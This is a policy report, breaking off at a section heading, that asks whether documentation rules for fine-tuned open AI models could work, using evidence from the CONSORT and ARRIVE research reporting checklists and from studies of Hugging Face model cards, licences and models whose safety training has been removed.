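# Can documentation rules for fine-tuned open AI models work? Evidence from research reporting checklists

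## What are reporting checklists, and what would a documentation rule for fine-tuned models ask for?

A reporting checklist sets out what a research paper of a given type should report. Medical journals have used such checklists since the 1990s, mainly for randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get a treatment and which get something else. Animal experiments have had their own widely adopted checklist since 2010. The checklists exist because authors kept leaving out details that readers needed to judge a result.

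People who release AI models can leave out details too. Anyone can download a freely available model, train it a little further on new data and put the result online. A rule requiring these people to document what they did would look a lot like a reporting checklist, and medicine has about thirty years of experience with how authors respond to those.

### Why medicine adopted checklists

Most readers of a trial know only what the researchers put in the paper. If a doctor who enrols patients can guess which treatment the next one will get, the doctor may steer healthier patients towards the new drug, perhaps without meaning to, and the drug will look better than it is. To rule this out, readers need to know how the researchers produced the random sequence and who could see it. Altman (1996), in *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials*, complained that authors often reported only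 the word "randomised", which could cover methods as weak as alternating patients between treatments. He wrote that "readers should not have to infer what was probably done."

The omissions were very common. *The CONSORT statement* (Moher, Schulz and Altman, 2001) cited a review of 122 trials of a common class of antidepressants, in which only one paper described its randomisation adequately. Reporting was better in broader samples but still poor. *CONSORT 2010 Explanation and Elaboration* (Moher, Hopewell and colleagues, 2010) states that 21% of 519 trial reports from 2000 and 34% of 616 from 2006 gave the method of assigning patients to groups.

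Animal research had the same problem. *Survey of the Quality of Experimental Design, Statistical Analysis and Reporting* (Kilkenny, Parsons and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 271 papers on rats, mice and primates from publicly funded research in Britain and the United States. Only 12% reported allocating animals to groups at random. In 4%, neither the methods nor the results section gave the number of animals. None of the 48 papers that the team examined more closely explained how the researchers chose their sample size.

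Their survey also shows how readers can misinterpret an omission. In the abstract, the authors wrote that 87% of the papers "did not use" randomisation, but they knew only that the papers did not mention it. When some of the same people cited the figure a year later, they changed the wording to "did not report using". A reader cannot tell from such a paper whether the laboratory randomised its animals and forgot to report it, or did not randomise them at all.

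### CONSORT and ARRIVE

In 1994 two groups independently published proposals for what a trial report should contain. Drummond Rennie urged them in the medical journal *JAMA* to combine their efforts, and they published the result in 1996 as CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. It had 21 items and a flow chart for tracking patients through the trial. Revisions increased the number of items to 22 in 2001, 25 in 2010 and 30 in 2025.

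Three items from the current version, which Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) set out in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, give the flavour:

- Item 10: important changes to the trial after it began, including any outcomes or analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, with the reason.
- Item 18: the mechanism that kept the random sequence hidden until each patient had a group, such as sealed opaque envelopes.
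- Item 20a: who was "blinded", meaning who did not know which patients were getting which treatment.

*CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist of detailed information* (Hopewell, Chan and Collins, 2025) is a longer companion document that specifies what counts as an answer. Under item 20a, authors must state whether the patients, carers, data collectors, outcome assessors and analysts were each blinded to treatment assignment. Authors who left patients out of the analysis must give the exact reason rather than just write "protocol deviation".

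The animal checklist, ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), is modelled on CONSORT. *Improving Bioscience Research Reporting* (Kilkenny, Browne and colleagues, 2010) published it with 20 items, including the number of animals in each group, how researchers allocated them, and their housing. *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) revised it to 21 items and split them into two sets. The "Essential 10" are the minimum and include the sample size and how researchers chose it, who knew which animals were in which group, and any rules for excluding animals or data. The "Recommended Set" includes housing, ethical approval and funding. The revisers thought journals probably lacked the staff time to implement the whole list, and a short list that an editor can check seemed a better place to start.

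Researchers can satisfy items on both checklists by reporting that they did not do something. Under ARRIVE, researchers who set no exclusion criteria say so. Under CONSORT, authors who do not plan to share their data say so and explain why. A trial in which everybody knew who was getting the drug can fully satisfy the blinding item, because the item covers what authors report, not how well they ran the trial. For this reason, Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) warned in *CONSORT 2010 Statement* against turning the checklist into a "quality score". They still hoped it would improve quality indirectly, since researchers who know they must describe their method have a reason to choose a defensible one.

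### Endorsement and enforcement

Journals differ widely in how hard they push authors to use checklists. When a journal or funder endorses a checklist, it says that authors should follow it but doesn't check that they did. More than a thousand journals endorsed ARRIVE in its first decade. According to Percie du Sert and colleagues, this typically meant recommending the checklist in the guidance for authors and reviewers. Most of the papers that researchers later sampled still lacked important items. Kilkenny and colleagues had not intended the original ARRIVE checklist to be mandatory.

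Enforcement means checking whether the required information is there and attaching a consequence if it is not. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, took an early step towards this. Altman announced that, from 1 January 1997, the journal would require trial reports to follow CONSORT and to be submitted with a completed checklist giving the manuscript page for each item. Editors would use the checklist and pass it on to the referees.

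A compulsory form does not fully enforce reporting, though, because a page number does not prove that the information is on that page. The 2001 CONSORT checklist, for example, had a single item covering both who could enter the trial and where it took place. An author who reported only who could enter could still give a page number and appear to have complied. Schulz and colleagues split the item in 2010 so that each half needed its own page number. This closes that gap, but someone still has to check that the information is on the page.

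### Open models and what people make from them

AI models like those behind chatbots consist mostly of weights, which are numbers the developer sets by training the model on data. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Training such a model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, but changing an existing one is cheap, so most people who release open models start from someone else's, which is called the base model.

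Developers can modify an open model in several ways. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new data, usually far less than was used to train the original, to improve it at one task or give it a certain style. Some developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, which works only with the base model. Quantising a model means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, though this usually reduces quality somewhat. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by some form of averaging, without new training.

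Different developers can apply these steps in sequence. One person can fine-tune a model that is already a fine-tune, a second can merge the result with another model, and a third can quantise the merge. The person who downloads it may then be four developers away from the company that trained the original.

Most of this passes through model hubs, websites that host models for download. The largest is Hugging Face, where each model has a page whose text is called the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, as short documents to accompany trained models. In its guidance for uploaders, *Model Cards*, Hugging Face advises that a card should describe the model, its intended uses and limits, its training method and training datasets, and its evaluation results.

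A card on Hugging Face consists of ordinary prose and a block of metadata fields, which are machine-readable entries for details such as the licence, the training datasets and the base model. Visitors can filter models by several of these fields, and Hugging Face uses the base-model field to list all the models derived from a given model. The guidance uses the word "should", so it counts as endorsement.

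### What the base model's card leaves out

A person deciding whether to use a fine-tuned model needs to know at least five things. Companies that train large models often publish long model cards, but the base model's card does not cover these things, because its developer wrote it about different weights, before the fine-tuned model existed.

Users need to know which base model was fine-tuned so they can find its original model card and learn whether a flaw discovered later in the base model might affect the fine-tuned one. Only the fine-tuner can reliably provide this information. Only the fine-tuner knows the new training data, too, and those data shape what the model has learned, including errors and private information. The fine-tuned model's licence can differ from the base model's, because the base model's terms may bind whoever builds on it and the new data may have their own terms.

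Evaluation results do not carry over either. Fine-tuning that improves a model at one task may make it worse at others, so the base model's scores are at best a rough guide. The same goes for safety behaviour, such as declining to help with dangerous requests. Developers usually train this into a model near the end, and fine-tuning alters the same weights, so it can erode the behaviour even when the new data are harmless and the fine-tuner did not intend it. For users, the effect on safety behaviour may be the most important of the five, and it is the one a fine-tuner is least likely to know without testing.

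A sensible rule would accept "not tested" as an answer, as the medical checklists do. The fine-tuner would only have to write one line, and users would know that no test was done, which a blank leaves unclear. The rule could also require less documentation for some models than for others. For a quantised copy, a link to the original model's card and a note on the quantisation method might be nearly enough.

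### Five links between a rule and a better decision

Documentation helps a user only if the document exists, it is complete and accurate, and somebody reads it and makes a different decision because of it. Coverage is the share of models that have the document. Completeness is the share of required items that a document reports, whether or not the contents are true. Accuracy is whether the contents match what the developer did or what the model is.

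An invented example shows how each step can fail. A developer working alone fine-tunes an open chat model on 30,000 questions and answers from a pet owners' forum and releases it as VetChat. A chain of veterinary clinics is looking for a model to answer customers' questions on its website.

*Existence.* The developer writes a decent model card, but a stranger then makes a quantised copy that runs on an ordinary laptop and uploads it without one. The clinics download that copy, so the version they use has no documentation.

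*Completeness.* The card lists the base model, the licence and a good score on a veterinary exam, but the developer did not think to mention that most of the people answering questions on the forum were other pet owners.

*Accuracy.* The developer fills in the safety section by pasting a paragraph from the base model's card, which states that the model declines to give doses of dangerous drugs. That was true of the base model, but many people on the forum recommend doses, and VetChat now does too. Medical trial reports can also be inaccurate. Moher and colleagues cite a check of 119 reports whose authors stated that they had analysed all patients in their original groups, which was untrue in 15 cases.

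The clinics' programmer filters the hub by task and size, then copies the line of code that downloads the top result without scrolling down to read the model card.

The programmer reads the card and finds a warning that the model may produce incorrect answers. Every other model on the shortlist has the same warning, so the warning gives the programmer no reason to choose a different one.

Because each link depends on the one before it, the losses multiply. Suppose, with numbers just as invented, that half of all such models have a card, half of those cards contain the item that matters to a given user, and four fifths of those entries are true. Two users in five read the entry, and one reader in four acts on it. Then

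0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.02,

so the documentation changes two decisions in a hundred. A rule that gave every model a card would double that to four, provided the extra cards were as good as the existing ones. They might well be worse, since people who write a card only because they have to have little reason to take care over it.

The arithmetic leaves out two possible benefits of a rule. A fine-tuner who has to fill in a line on safety behaviour may decide to run the test, which can lead to a better model even if nobody reads the card. Schulz and colleagues hoped for this indirect effect in trials. Metadata fields can also be useful without a human reader, as when a company's software rejects any model whose licence field is blank.

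### Where the analogy first breaks down

Trial reports and model cards are similar enough that medicine's experience with reporting checklists is worth studying. In both, the writer knows what happened, and readers who weren't involved have to rely on the result. Leaving something out is also easier than reporting it, and sometimes makes the work look better.

Researchers who run a trial need a journal to accept their paper, because their careers and grants depend on publication. The journal acts as a gatekeeper, since its editor can hold the paper back until the checklist is in order. A person who uploads a model needs no one's approval. Anyone with an account can put one on Hugging Face, and no editor reads the model card before the files go live. The hub controls the hosting, so it could choose to act as a gatekeeper too. But a researcher rejected by one journal still has to persuade another,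 while a fine-tuner who dislikes the hub's form can post the same files on their own website that afternoon.

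## How well are fine-tuned open models documented now?

About two thirds of the models on Hugging Face have a model card, and most of the cards are short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers all 1.86 million models then on the hub and reports that 67% had a card. The median card had about 238 words, while a few very long ones raised the average to 436. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports nearly the same coverage, with more than 31% of models lacking a card in March 2025.

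Coverage is harder to measure for fine-tuned models alone, because researchers can usually recognise one only if its uploader named the base model. Laufer and colleagues found that almost every model with a recorded parent or child had a card, but this probably overstates coverage of fine-tuned models. The base-model entry is normally in the metadata block at the top of the card, so a fine-tuner who writes no card usually leaves no link to the base model either. Some of the 600,000 or so models without a card are probably fine-tunes that nobody can trace.

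### How cards change from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues used the recorded links to build family trees. A base model is the parent of the models fine-tuned from it, and those models are siblings. One IBM model had 146 descendants over several generations.

To compare related models, the researchers treated each model's metadata as a list of terms, such as its licence, language and task. They gave more weight to terms that few models on the hub used, then scored the overlap between two models from 0 to 1. Siblings were more alike than parent and child. Fine-tuners evidently tend to make the same changes, because random changes would differ between siblings and leave them less alike than parent and child. The researchers found the same pattern in the text of the cards.

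One of those shared changes is a shorter card. Where both the parent and the derivative model had a card, the parent's was about twice as long, a difference of around 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found this wording in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not of merged or quantised models, which suggests that fine-tuning software adds it.

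Neither figure measures effort cleanly. The length comparison counts a parent's card once for every child, so the long cards of a few popular company models strongly affect the result. A short card can also be adequate if it links to the parent's card and covers what is new. The 30% figure misses cards made with tools that use different wording, and it includes cards that a program started and a person completed properly. Still, a 238-word card has little room to describe what is new about a fine-tuned model.

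### Licences get looser

The licence is one of the few items that researchers can compare across a whole family of models, because most uploaders who give one pick it from a standard list. Laufer and colleagues looked at 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of them, or about 48,000.

The changes mostly went in one direction. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes went down the ranking. Licences that restrict what people may do with a model, including Google's for Gemma and Meta's for Llama, were near the top, and standard licences with few or no restrictions on use were further down.

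Gemma's licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the agreement. Fine-tuners who changed the licence most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, two common software licences that contain no such terms. A company that checks only the fine-tuned model's licence field would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it can use the model for almost anything.

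Laufer and colleagues compared licence labels but did not check each pair against the legal text, so nobody knows how many of the 48,000 changes broke the parent's terms. But the result shows that a completed licence field can mislead, and a rule that only required the field to be filled in would not catch this.

### What the cards contain

In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) checked whether developers had documented evaluation and risks. They started with the 700,072 repositories on Hugging Face in June 2024 (a repository is the set of files in one upload). They kept only the "service-ready" ones, which had at least one of seven signs that somebody could use the model, such as a stated task or a button offering code to load it. This left 456,545 projects, including both base models and fine-tunes.

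The team scanned the cards with a tool, built by Hugging Face staff, that detects whether a section has been filled in. They then excluded placeholder text, such as the "More information needed" that some training programs put under every heading, and a stock sentence about being aware of the model's risks that doesn't name any. They counted a project with no card as having documented nothing.

After this cleaning, 15.9% of the projects included some evaluation and 2.2% included information on risks or limits. Only 0.7% reported the carbon emissions from training, and about one project in a thousand covered all three. The share with risk information was much lower than Liang and colleagues had reported in 2024. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the difference to having removed placeholders.

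The 2.2% may be too low, because the scanner looks for particular sections and could miss risks discussed under an unusual heading. It may also be too generous, because the team did not judge the quality of the risk text, and a single vague sentence of the developer's own would have counted.

Individuals, rather than companies or universities, had contributed about 88% of the projects, so a documentation rule would apply mainly to people without a legal department or a safety team. Chakraborti and colleagues also analyzed 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. Projects with larger teams were more likely to document risks. The odds of documenting risks were also about two and a half times as high for models with a documented evaluation as for those without one, after adjusting for other project features.

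Among 789 models on Hugging Face's main public leaderboard for language models, those with higher accuracy were less likely to have risk documentation, with the odds roughly halved for each standard deviation increase in accuracy. The researchers suspect that competing for rank draws attention away from risks. That is plausible, but only about 70 of the models had any risk documentation, so the estimate is based on few cases.

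Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, come closer to measuring fine-tuned models on their own. They needed public fine-tunes for a safety experiment, and in January 2026 they collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters made from four small base models. They kept 1,298 whose cards contained words to do with fine-tuning or safety. A language model then answered four yes-or-no questions about each card:

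- 82% stated the task.
- 82% stated the fine-tuning method.
- 28% stated the training dataset.
- 11% stated any safety-related aim or measure.

Only 5% of the cards covered all four. Cards for fine-tunes of a larger base model, Llama 3.1 8B, were slightly better, with 35% stating the dataset and 14% mentioning safety. The keyword filter inflates these results because it removed the least informative cards. If none of the discarded cards mentioned safety, the share for the small models falls from 11% to about 5%.

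### Popular models look much better

Documentation looks better among the most popular models on Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open models in January 2026. All but two had a model card, 85% had an explicit licence, and 75% had at least one safety-related word in their documentation. Only 21% referred to an acceptable-use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids.

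Smaller reviews of selected cards also found good coverage of technical details. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and found the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements in more than 90%. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) closely examined ten cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five from models trending at the time. All ten described the quality of the training or evaluation, and six gave some assessment of risk. Fairness, explainability and the user's control over the model got little attention even in this favourable sample.

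Estimates for safety information range from 2% to 75%, partly because the researchers looked at different models and counted different things.

| Who counted | Which models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable projects | Text on risks or limits, without placeholders | 2.2% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 7,092 with public size and training data | The same | 7.9% |
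| Han and Takahashi | 1,298 small fine-tunes, filtered by keyword | Any safety-related aim or measure | 11% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 selected cards | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | At least one safety-related word | 75% |

The last figure is the easiest to reach, since one word is enough to count. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no supporting test or observed failure. A programme that only required documentation to mention safety could quickly meet its target for the top 500 models without helping a clinic choose between them.

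A model's popularity is only a rough guide to how well it is documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites earlier work that rated model cards from 0 to 5 and found higher scores among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the bottom 1,000. But within the top 500, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms the documentation contained. The developer mattered more. Documentation for Meta's and Google's models tended to contain many such terms, and that for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

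### What is usually there and what is missing

Most reasonably informative cards for fine-tuned models give the model's task, but the five things a user most needs to know are less reliably available.

*Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* cites a study of 63,000 models in which 30% named a base model. Some of the others were presumably trained from scratch and had no base model. Even when the field is filled in, it may not identify the base model. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, collected 760,460 models in July 2024 and found 16,477 cases in which a developer gave the base model's name without its owner. Names are not unique on Hugging Face, and 39 other models had the same name as the popular base model "roberta-base". Another 2,501 entries matched no model that he could find, and 675 models were listed as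 their own base.

*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models in which 14% disclosed their training datasets. Stalnaker also found 34,159 dataset entries that he could not match to any public dataset on the hub. The datasets may have been private, deleted or hosted elsewhere, and some entries were probably typing errors. Typing a dataset's name takes a few seconds, so lack of time is unlikely to be the only reason so many developers leave it out. Stalnaker thinks somebody would have to ask the developers to find out why they do.

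Stalnaker found a machine-readable licence for 38% of models, while *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports 73% in a sample of about 98,000. The samples differ too much for these figures to show that practice has improved. In Stalnaker's collection, 4,419 of the models with a licence entry listed it as "unknown", an option that Hugging Face offers without explaining when to choose it.

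*Evaluation results.* The 15.9% that Chakraborti and colleagues found is the best available figure for the whole hub. It covers any kind of evaluation, so it includes developers who reported only an accuracy score and not where the model fails.

Developers seldom document how fine-tuning affects a model's safety behaviour, and users can't safely assume that an unreported effect is absent. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) think it likely that most well-intentioned developers don't know that even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Developers who don't know about the problem have no reason to test for it or report it.

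When Fraser and colleagues made trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup, the safety results varied a surprising amount. A single score on a model card may therefore reflect the particular run as much as the fine-tuning data, and a useful entry would need to explain how the developer tested the model.

The missing items are mostly the ones that would take somebody time or require them to find something out. Fine-tuning software already has the method and often the base model, so it can add them to a card without any work from the developer. But it has no record of where the data originally came from or how the finished model responds to a dangerous request. Risk sections are also hard to write. Participants in an internal Hugging Face study cited by Chakraborti and colleagues found them the longest and most difficult part of the card.

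### Models with their safeguards removed

Some people modify open models to stop them refusing dangerous requests, and many advertise the change. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 repositories of such models by searching names, tags and cards for words that uploaders commonly use to signal it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to March 2026, also found largely through keywords. Both totals count repositories, so they can include several copies of the same model.

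These searches found more than a thousand accounts that stated publicly that a model's safeguards had been removed, though no rule required them to. The searches cannot show what share of uploaders who remove safeguards disclose it, because they would be unlikely to find a model whose uploader wrote nothing about the removal.

They were not always as clear about the base model. 10a Labs could not establish the origin of the base model for 777 of the 12,360 repositories, or about 6%. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* also reports that the original model family is sometimes concealed or hard to determine. A user may therefore learn that safeguards were removed, but not from which model.

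Han and Takahashi's shortlist includes two models whose developers had removed refusals and said so on the card. Both got a "yes" for safety documentation, because the question covered any safety-related aim. Some of the 11% in their larger count may therefore be notices that a model has less protection than its parent. Developers had trained two other models on the shortlist on a dataset labelled as harmful. Neither model had a safety note, but both had the word "harmful" in their names.

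People who deliberately remove a model's safeguards have a reason to disclose it, because the label helps interested users find the model. The developer of VetChat, the invented veterinary chatbot, weakened its safeguards by accident and has no such reason. A keyword search would miss VetChat, and users could not learn from its card whether it still refuses to give dangerous doses.

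## Did papers improve when journals endorsed or required checklists?

Hugging Face tells uploaders what a model card should contain but doesn't check whether they follow the advice. Most journals that adopted CONSORT or ARRIVE also recommended the checklist at first without checking whether researchers followed it. Trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than those in other journals, although the endorsement may not have been the cause. In animal research, endorsement seems to have made little difference.

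In a randomised trial, the journal *PLOS ONE* required some authors to fill in the checklist. Most returned it, but their papers were barely more complete than those in the control group.

### Trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT

The broadest evidence on endorsement comes from *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), which combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trial reports. It is the short version of a Cochrane review, one of a series of systematic reviews that doctors use to weigh medical evidence. Each evaluation counted how many reports included certain CONSORT items. Turner and colleagues sorted the counts into 27 outcomes: the 22 items on the 2001 checklist, four separate questions about blinding, and a total score.

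Reports in endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 outcomes. For five of them, chance was an unlikely explanation:

- Reports were 81% more likely to explain adequately how the researchers kept the random sequence hidden.
- They were 61% more likely to explain how the researchers chose the sample size.
- They were 59% more likely to explain how the researchers produced the random sequence.
- They were 7% more likely to give an adequate scientific background.
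- Their total scores were higher by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

Relative increases like these can sound more impressive than they are. *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* (Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) gives the absolute figures behind the first one. In endorsing journals, 45% of reports adequately described how the researchers hid the sequence, compared with 22% in other journals. (The ratio of those figures is a little above 1.81 because the review averaged the ratios from separate evaluations instead of pooling all the trials.) So even on the item with the largest gain, more than half of the reports in endorsing journals lacked an adequate description, which readers need in order to trust the result.

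It is also unclear how much of the gain came from endorsement. None of the 50 evaluations was an experiment. Journals decided for themselves whether to endorse CONSORT, and the ones that did may have differed in other ways. For example, a journal with a statistician on its staff might be more likely both to endorse a checklist and to send back a paper with missing details. Eleven evaluations avoided this problem by comparing the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT, but reporting may have been improving everywhere in those years. Turner and colleagues also rated the validity of many evaluations as low or unclear, and the results varied a lot between evaluations.

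Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser if it had published an editorial in favour of CONSORT, mentioned it in the instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the journals that required the checklist and not from those that only recommended CONSORT. The team couldn't separate the two groups, because journals seldom publish what their editors do with the checklist. Three of the five authors had led the development of CONSORT, and even they concluded only that endorsement "may benefit" reporting.

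### What journals told their authors

Endorsement can't do much if authors don't hear about it, and many journals mentioned CONSORT only weakly or not at all. In 2014, Shamseer and colleagues read the instructions to authors of 168 leading medical journals. CONSORT appeared in 106 of them (63%), up from 22% in a similar survey in 2003. Of the 106, 44 told authors they must use CONSORT, 56 recommended it (typically by writing that authors "should" follow it), and six were too vague to classify. Only 38 journals, fewer than a quarter of those surveyed, required a completed checklist with the submission.

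Some of the instructions were also out of date. Eleven journals cited the 2001 version of CONSORT, and two cited the 1996 version, although most of the endorsing journals linked to the CONSORT website.

Other journals endorsed a checklist but did not mention it in their instructions to authors. CONSORT and ARRIVE both publish lists of the journals that support them. Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert (2024), in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research*, compared these lists with the author instructions of 559 journals from 11 large publishers. Of the 90 journals listed as endorsing CONSORT, 73 mentioned it in their instructions. Of the 124 listed for ARRIVE, 76 did. The gap was widest at BMC, a publisher of open-access journals, which had 41 journals on the ARRIVE list but only five that mentioned ARRIVE in their instructions. Wang and colleagues did not count general links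 to a library of guidelines, through which some authors may have found the checklist.

When a study finds that endorsement had no effect, one possible reason is that many authors never saw the endorsement. The same could easily happen with model cards, because a fine-tuner whose training software uploads the model and writes the card may never open Hugging Face's guidance.

### Animal papers before and after ARRIVE

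ARRIVE gained support quickly after its publication in 2010, so researchers soon looked for an effect. *Two Years Later* (Baker, Lidster and colleagues, 2014) examined papers on experiments in rodents with a condition resembling multiple sclerosis. The papers appeared in PLOS and Nature journals in the two years before and the two years after their publishers endorsed ARRIVE.

About one in five of the later papers mentioned blinding, much as in earlier surveys. Only 10% of the PLOS papers and none of the Nature papers mentioned randomisation. None of the PLOS papers and 7% of the Nature papers mentioned a sample size calculation. Authors did become more likely to report the animals' species, sex and age, though about a third of the PLOS papers still left out sex.

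Baker and colleagues had only 14 Nature papers published after the endorsement, so the 7% is a single paper. None of the senior authors worked in Britain, where ARRIVE originated and was best known. Some of the experiments had probably also begun before ARRIVE existed, but researchers could still have described them properly.

Nearly all the papers did include one item, a statement that an ethics committee had approved the work. Baker and colleagues note that few papers included this statement some years earlier and that journals now commonly ask for it. They take the increase as proof that editors who want to change what authors report can do so.

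When papers are compared only before and after endorsement, anything else that changed in those years will look like an effect of endorsement. In *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by including journals that had not endorsed ARRIVE. They scored 236 papers from 2009 and 2015 on animal welfare, anaesthesia and pain relief. Five of the journals supported ARRIVE by 2015 and two did not.

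In the supporting journals, the average paper fully reported 55% of the ARRIVE items in 2009 and 61% in 2015. The average rose at least as much, from 52% to 60%, in the other two journals, which never mentioned ARRIVE to their authors. If Leung and colleagues had looked only at the supporting journals, they would have found a statistically significant improvement and might well have credited ARRIVE.

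This is better evidence than the before-and-after studies, but it has limits. With only two non-supporting journals, a change at one of them could have a large effect on the comparison. Something evidently did change, because the share of papers in those two journals with a full ethics statement rose from 37% to 82%. ARRIVE may also have helped authors in both groups, since a researcher who hears about the checklist from a funder can use it in any journal. Leung and colleagues tested whether it matters that a journal mentions ARRIVE in its instructions, and in their sample it did not seem to.

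Later reviews find more progress but the same gaps. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting quality of animal research*, scored 943 experiments in the journals that had published ARRIVE or its 2020 revision, where authors might be most likely to take it seriously. They rated a paper's reporting "poor" if it earned less than half of the possible points. The share of poor papers fell from 46% in the five years before ARRIVE to 26% from 2014 to 2019, and to just under 10% in 2021.

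The first drop comes from a fair comparison, since the journals were the same four and the checklist was the same. The second is harder to interpret because the 2021 papers came from almost entirely different journals and Lin and colleagues scored them against the revised checklist. Some items were still almost always missing. From 2014 to 2019, 92% of the papers did not report a sample size calculation, and in 2021, 89% did not state the rules for including or excluding animals.

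Lin and colleagues also found better reporting in journals whose instructions required ARRIVE than in those that only encouraged it. This gives some support to stricter rules, but the comparison has the same problem as the CONSORT ones, because journals that require ARRIVE may also have more careful editors.

Weak reporting extends beyond a few fields or countries. *Quality of interventional animal experiments in Chinese journals* reviewed 4,342 studies and found that about half of the requirements were met in fewer than half of the papers. Reporting does vary by field, though. *Still to ARRIVE at adequate reporting of orthodontic studies involving animal models* reviewed 384 studies from 2018 to 2023 and found that only about a third lacked a sample size calculation.

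### Slow improvement in trial reports

The longest record for trials comes from *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025). They used a language model to check whether each of 21,041 trial reports covered the items on the 2010 CONSORT checklist, one item at a time.

In trials published from 1966 to 1990, authors reported 27% of the items, compared with 34% in the 1990s and 57% from 2010 to 2024. So reporting has improved a great deal since CONSORT appeared in 1996. We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement is due to CONSORT, because medical research changed in many other ways over the same period, and most of these journals will have endorsed CONSORT at different times or not at all.

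Reporting rates for individual items also differed widely from the average. Across all years, 96% of the reports explained the scientific background, but only 16% described how the researchers had hidden the random sequence. Authors were good at reporting the items they would have covered without a checklist. Some of the missing information may have been in a separate protocol or trial registry, which the model did not analyze.

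Reporting does not always improve. *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine* (2025) checked abstracts published in leading dental journals from 2015 to 2023 against a version of CONSORT written for abstracts. The abstracts covered about 40% of the items in every year.

### *PLOS ONE* tests a compulsory form

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes IICARus, a trial at *PLOS ONE* of a kind that research on endorsement had lacked. The journal was a good place for it because in 2015 it was publishing about 32,000 papers a year, some 5,000 of them on live animals.

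Between March and June 2015, the team randomly divided 1,689 newly submitted animal research papers into two groups. The journal handled 844 as usual. For the other 845, staff emailed the authors that the paper could not go forward until they had completed an ARRIVE checklist showing the page where each item appeared. If the authors didn't return the checklist, staff asked once more.

The requirement was weaker than the email suggested. If an author ignored both requests, the paper still went forward, and nobody at the journal compared the completed forms with the papers.

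Authors, editors and referees did not know they were part of an experiment. The journal accepted 672 papers, 340 from the usual group and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract of Hair and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives the total as 762.) Only accepted papers received a score, which could have skewed the comparison if the checklist had affected which papers the journal accepted. But the acceptance rates were similar in both groups, at 55% and 51% of the papers that stayed in the trial.

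Staff removed the checklists from the files before scoring so that the assessors could not tell which group a paper was in. Two trained assessors scored each paper separately, and a third settled disagreements. The assessors answered about a hundred detailed questions, which the team combined into 38 subitems of the ARRIVE checklist.

No paper in either group reported all 38 subitems. The median paper reported 36.8% of the relevant subitems (14) in the usual group and 39.5% (15) in the checklist group. After adjusting for the many comparisons, Hair and colleagues found a significant difference on only one subitem, husbandry details such as lighting, temperature and food.

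| What the paper reported | Usual handling | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Husbandry details | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether researchers allocated animals at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Blinded assessment of outcomes | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Exclusion of animals | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| How researchers chose the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Randomisation, blinding, exclusions and sample size together | 1.5% | 0.9% |

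The form also delayed papers. Those in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six, and took 13 days instead of nine to be assigned an editor. Both figures include time spent waiting for authors to reply. After that, both groups moved through review at the same speed.

Authors submitted a checklist for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, or just over 90%. Leaving out the other 31 papers hardly changed the results. The policy would have looked like a success if *PLOS ONE* had judged it by how many checklists it received.

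### A small effect rather than none

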